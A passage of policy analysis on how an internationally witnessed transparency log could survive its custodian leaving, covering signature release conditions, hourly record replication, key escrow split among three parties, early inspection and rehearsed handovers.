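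The conditions for releasing the signature should depend on what the custodian does as well as what it declares. The depositary could release it when a withdrawal takes effect, or after 14 days without a new cosigned checkpoint or a complete deposit of records. The witnesses' dates would show whether cosigned checkpoints had stopped. The depositary should first check that the custodian was at fault, because one bloc could cause the gap by withholding its own cosignatures. ICANN's experience suggests that this check can't avoid some judgement.

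The custodian should send copies of new records to others every hour. It could send them with each checkpoint to the standby custodian and an escrow agent in each bloc, and witnesses could refuse to cosign the next checkpoint until the recipients confirm that their copies produce the right root. A custodian that left without warning could then withhold only about an hour of records. This would give the witnesses more work. A failure at one recipient could also stop the log if all three had to confirm, so the rule should require confirmation from only two.

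When the custodian disappears, the parties treat the largest checkpoint cosigned by a quorum of witnesses as final and put it in the successor log's first record. The reserve witnesses should already have been saving checkpoints for years, even though their cosignatures didn't count toward the quorum, so that they can compare the final checkpoint with their own copies.

The original data behind the hashes will be the hardest to secure. A data-centre operator could deposit encrypted copies abroad and split the decryption key into three shares, held by the host state, its rival and a neutral body, with any two sufficient. The data could then still be read if the host left. But the host would have to accept that the other two could open its most sensitive files without it, and many states would refuse. A less demanding measure is to check records early. If inspectors complete their random checks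 within 90 days, a departing state can take at most about three months of unchecked data with it, although nobody could re-examine the older data.

The parties should also rehearse the handover. Once a year, the standby custodian could rebuild the log from escrow, open a test successor log and obtain cosignatures from the remaining witnesses while one bloc sits out. The test should use separate names and keys so that nobody can later present its checkpoints as real.
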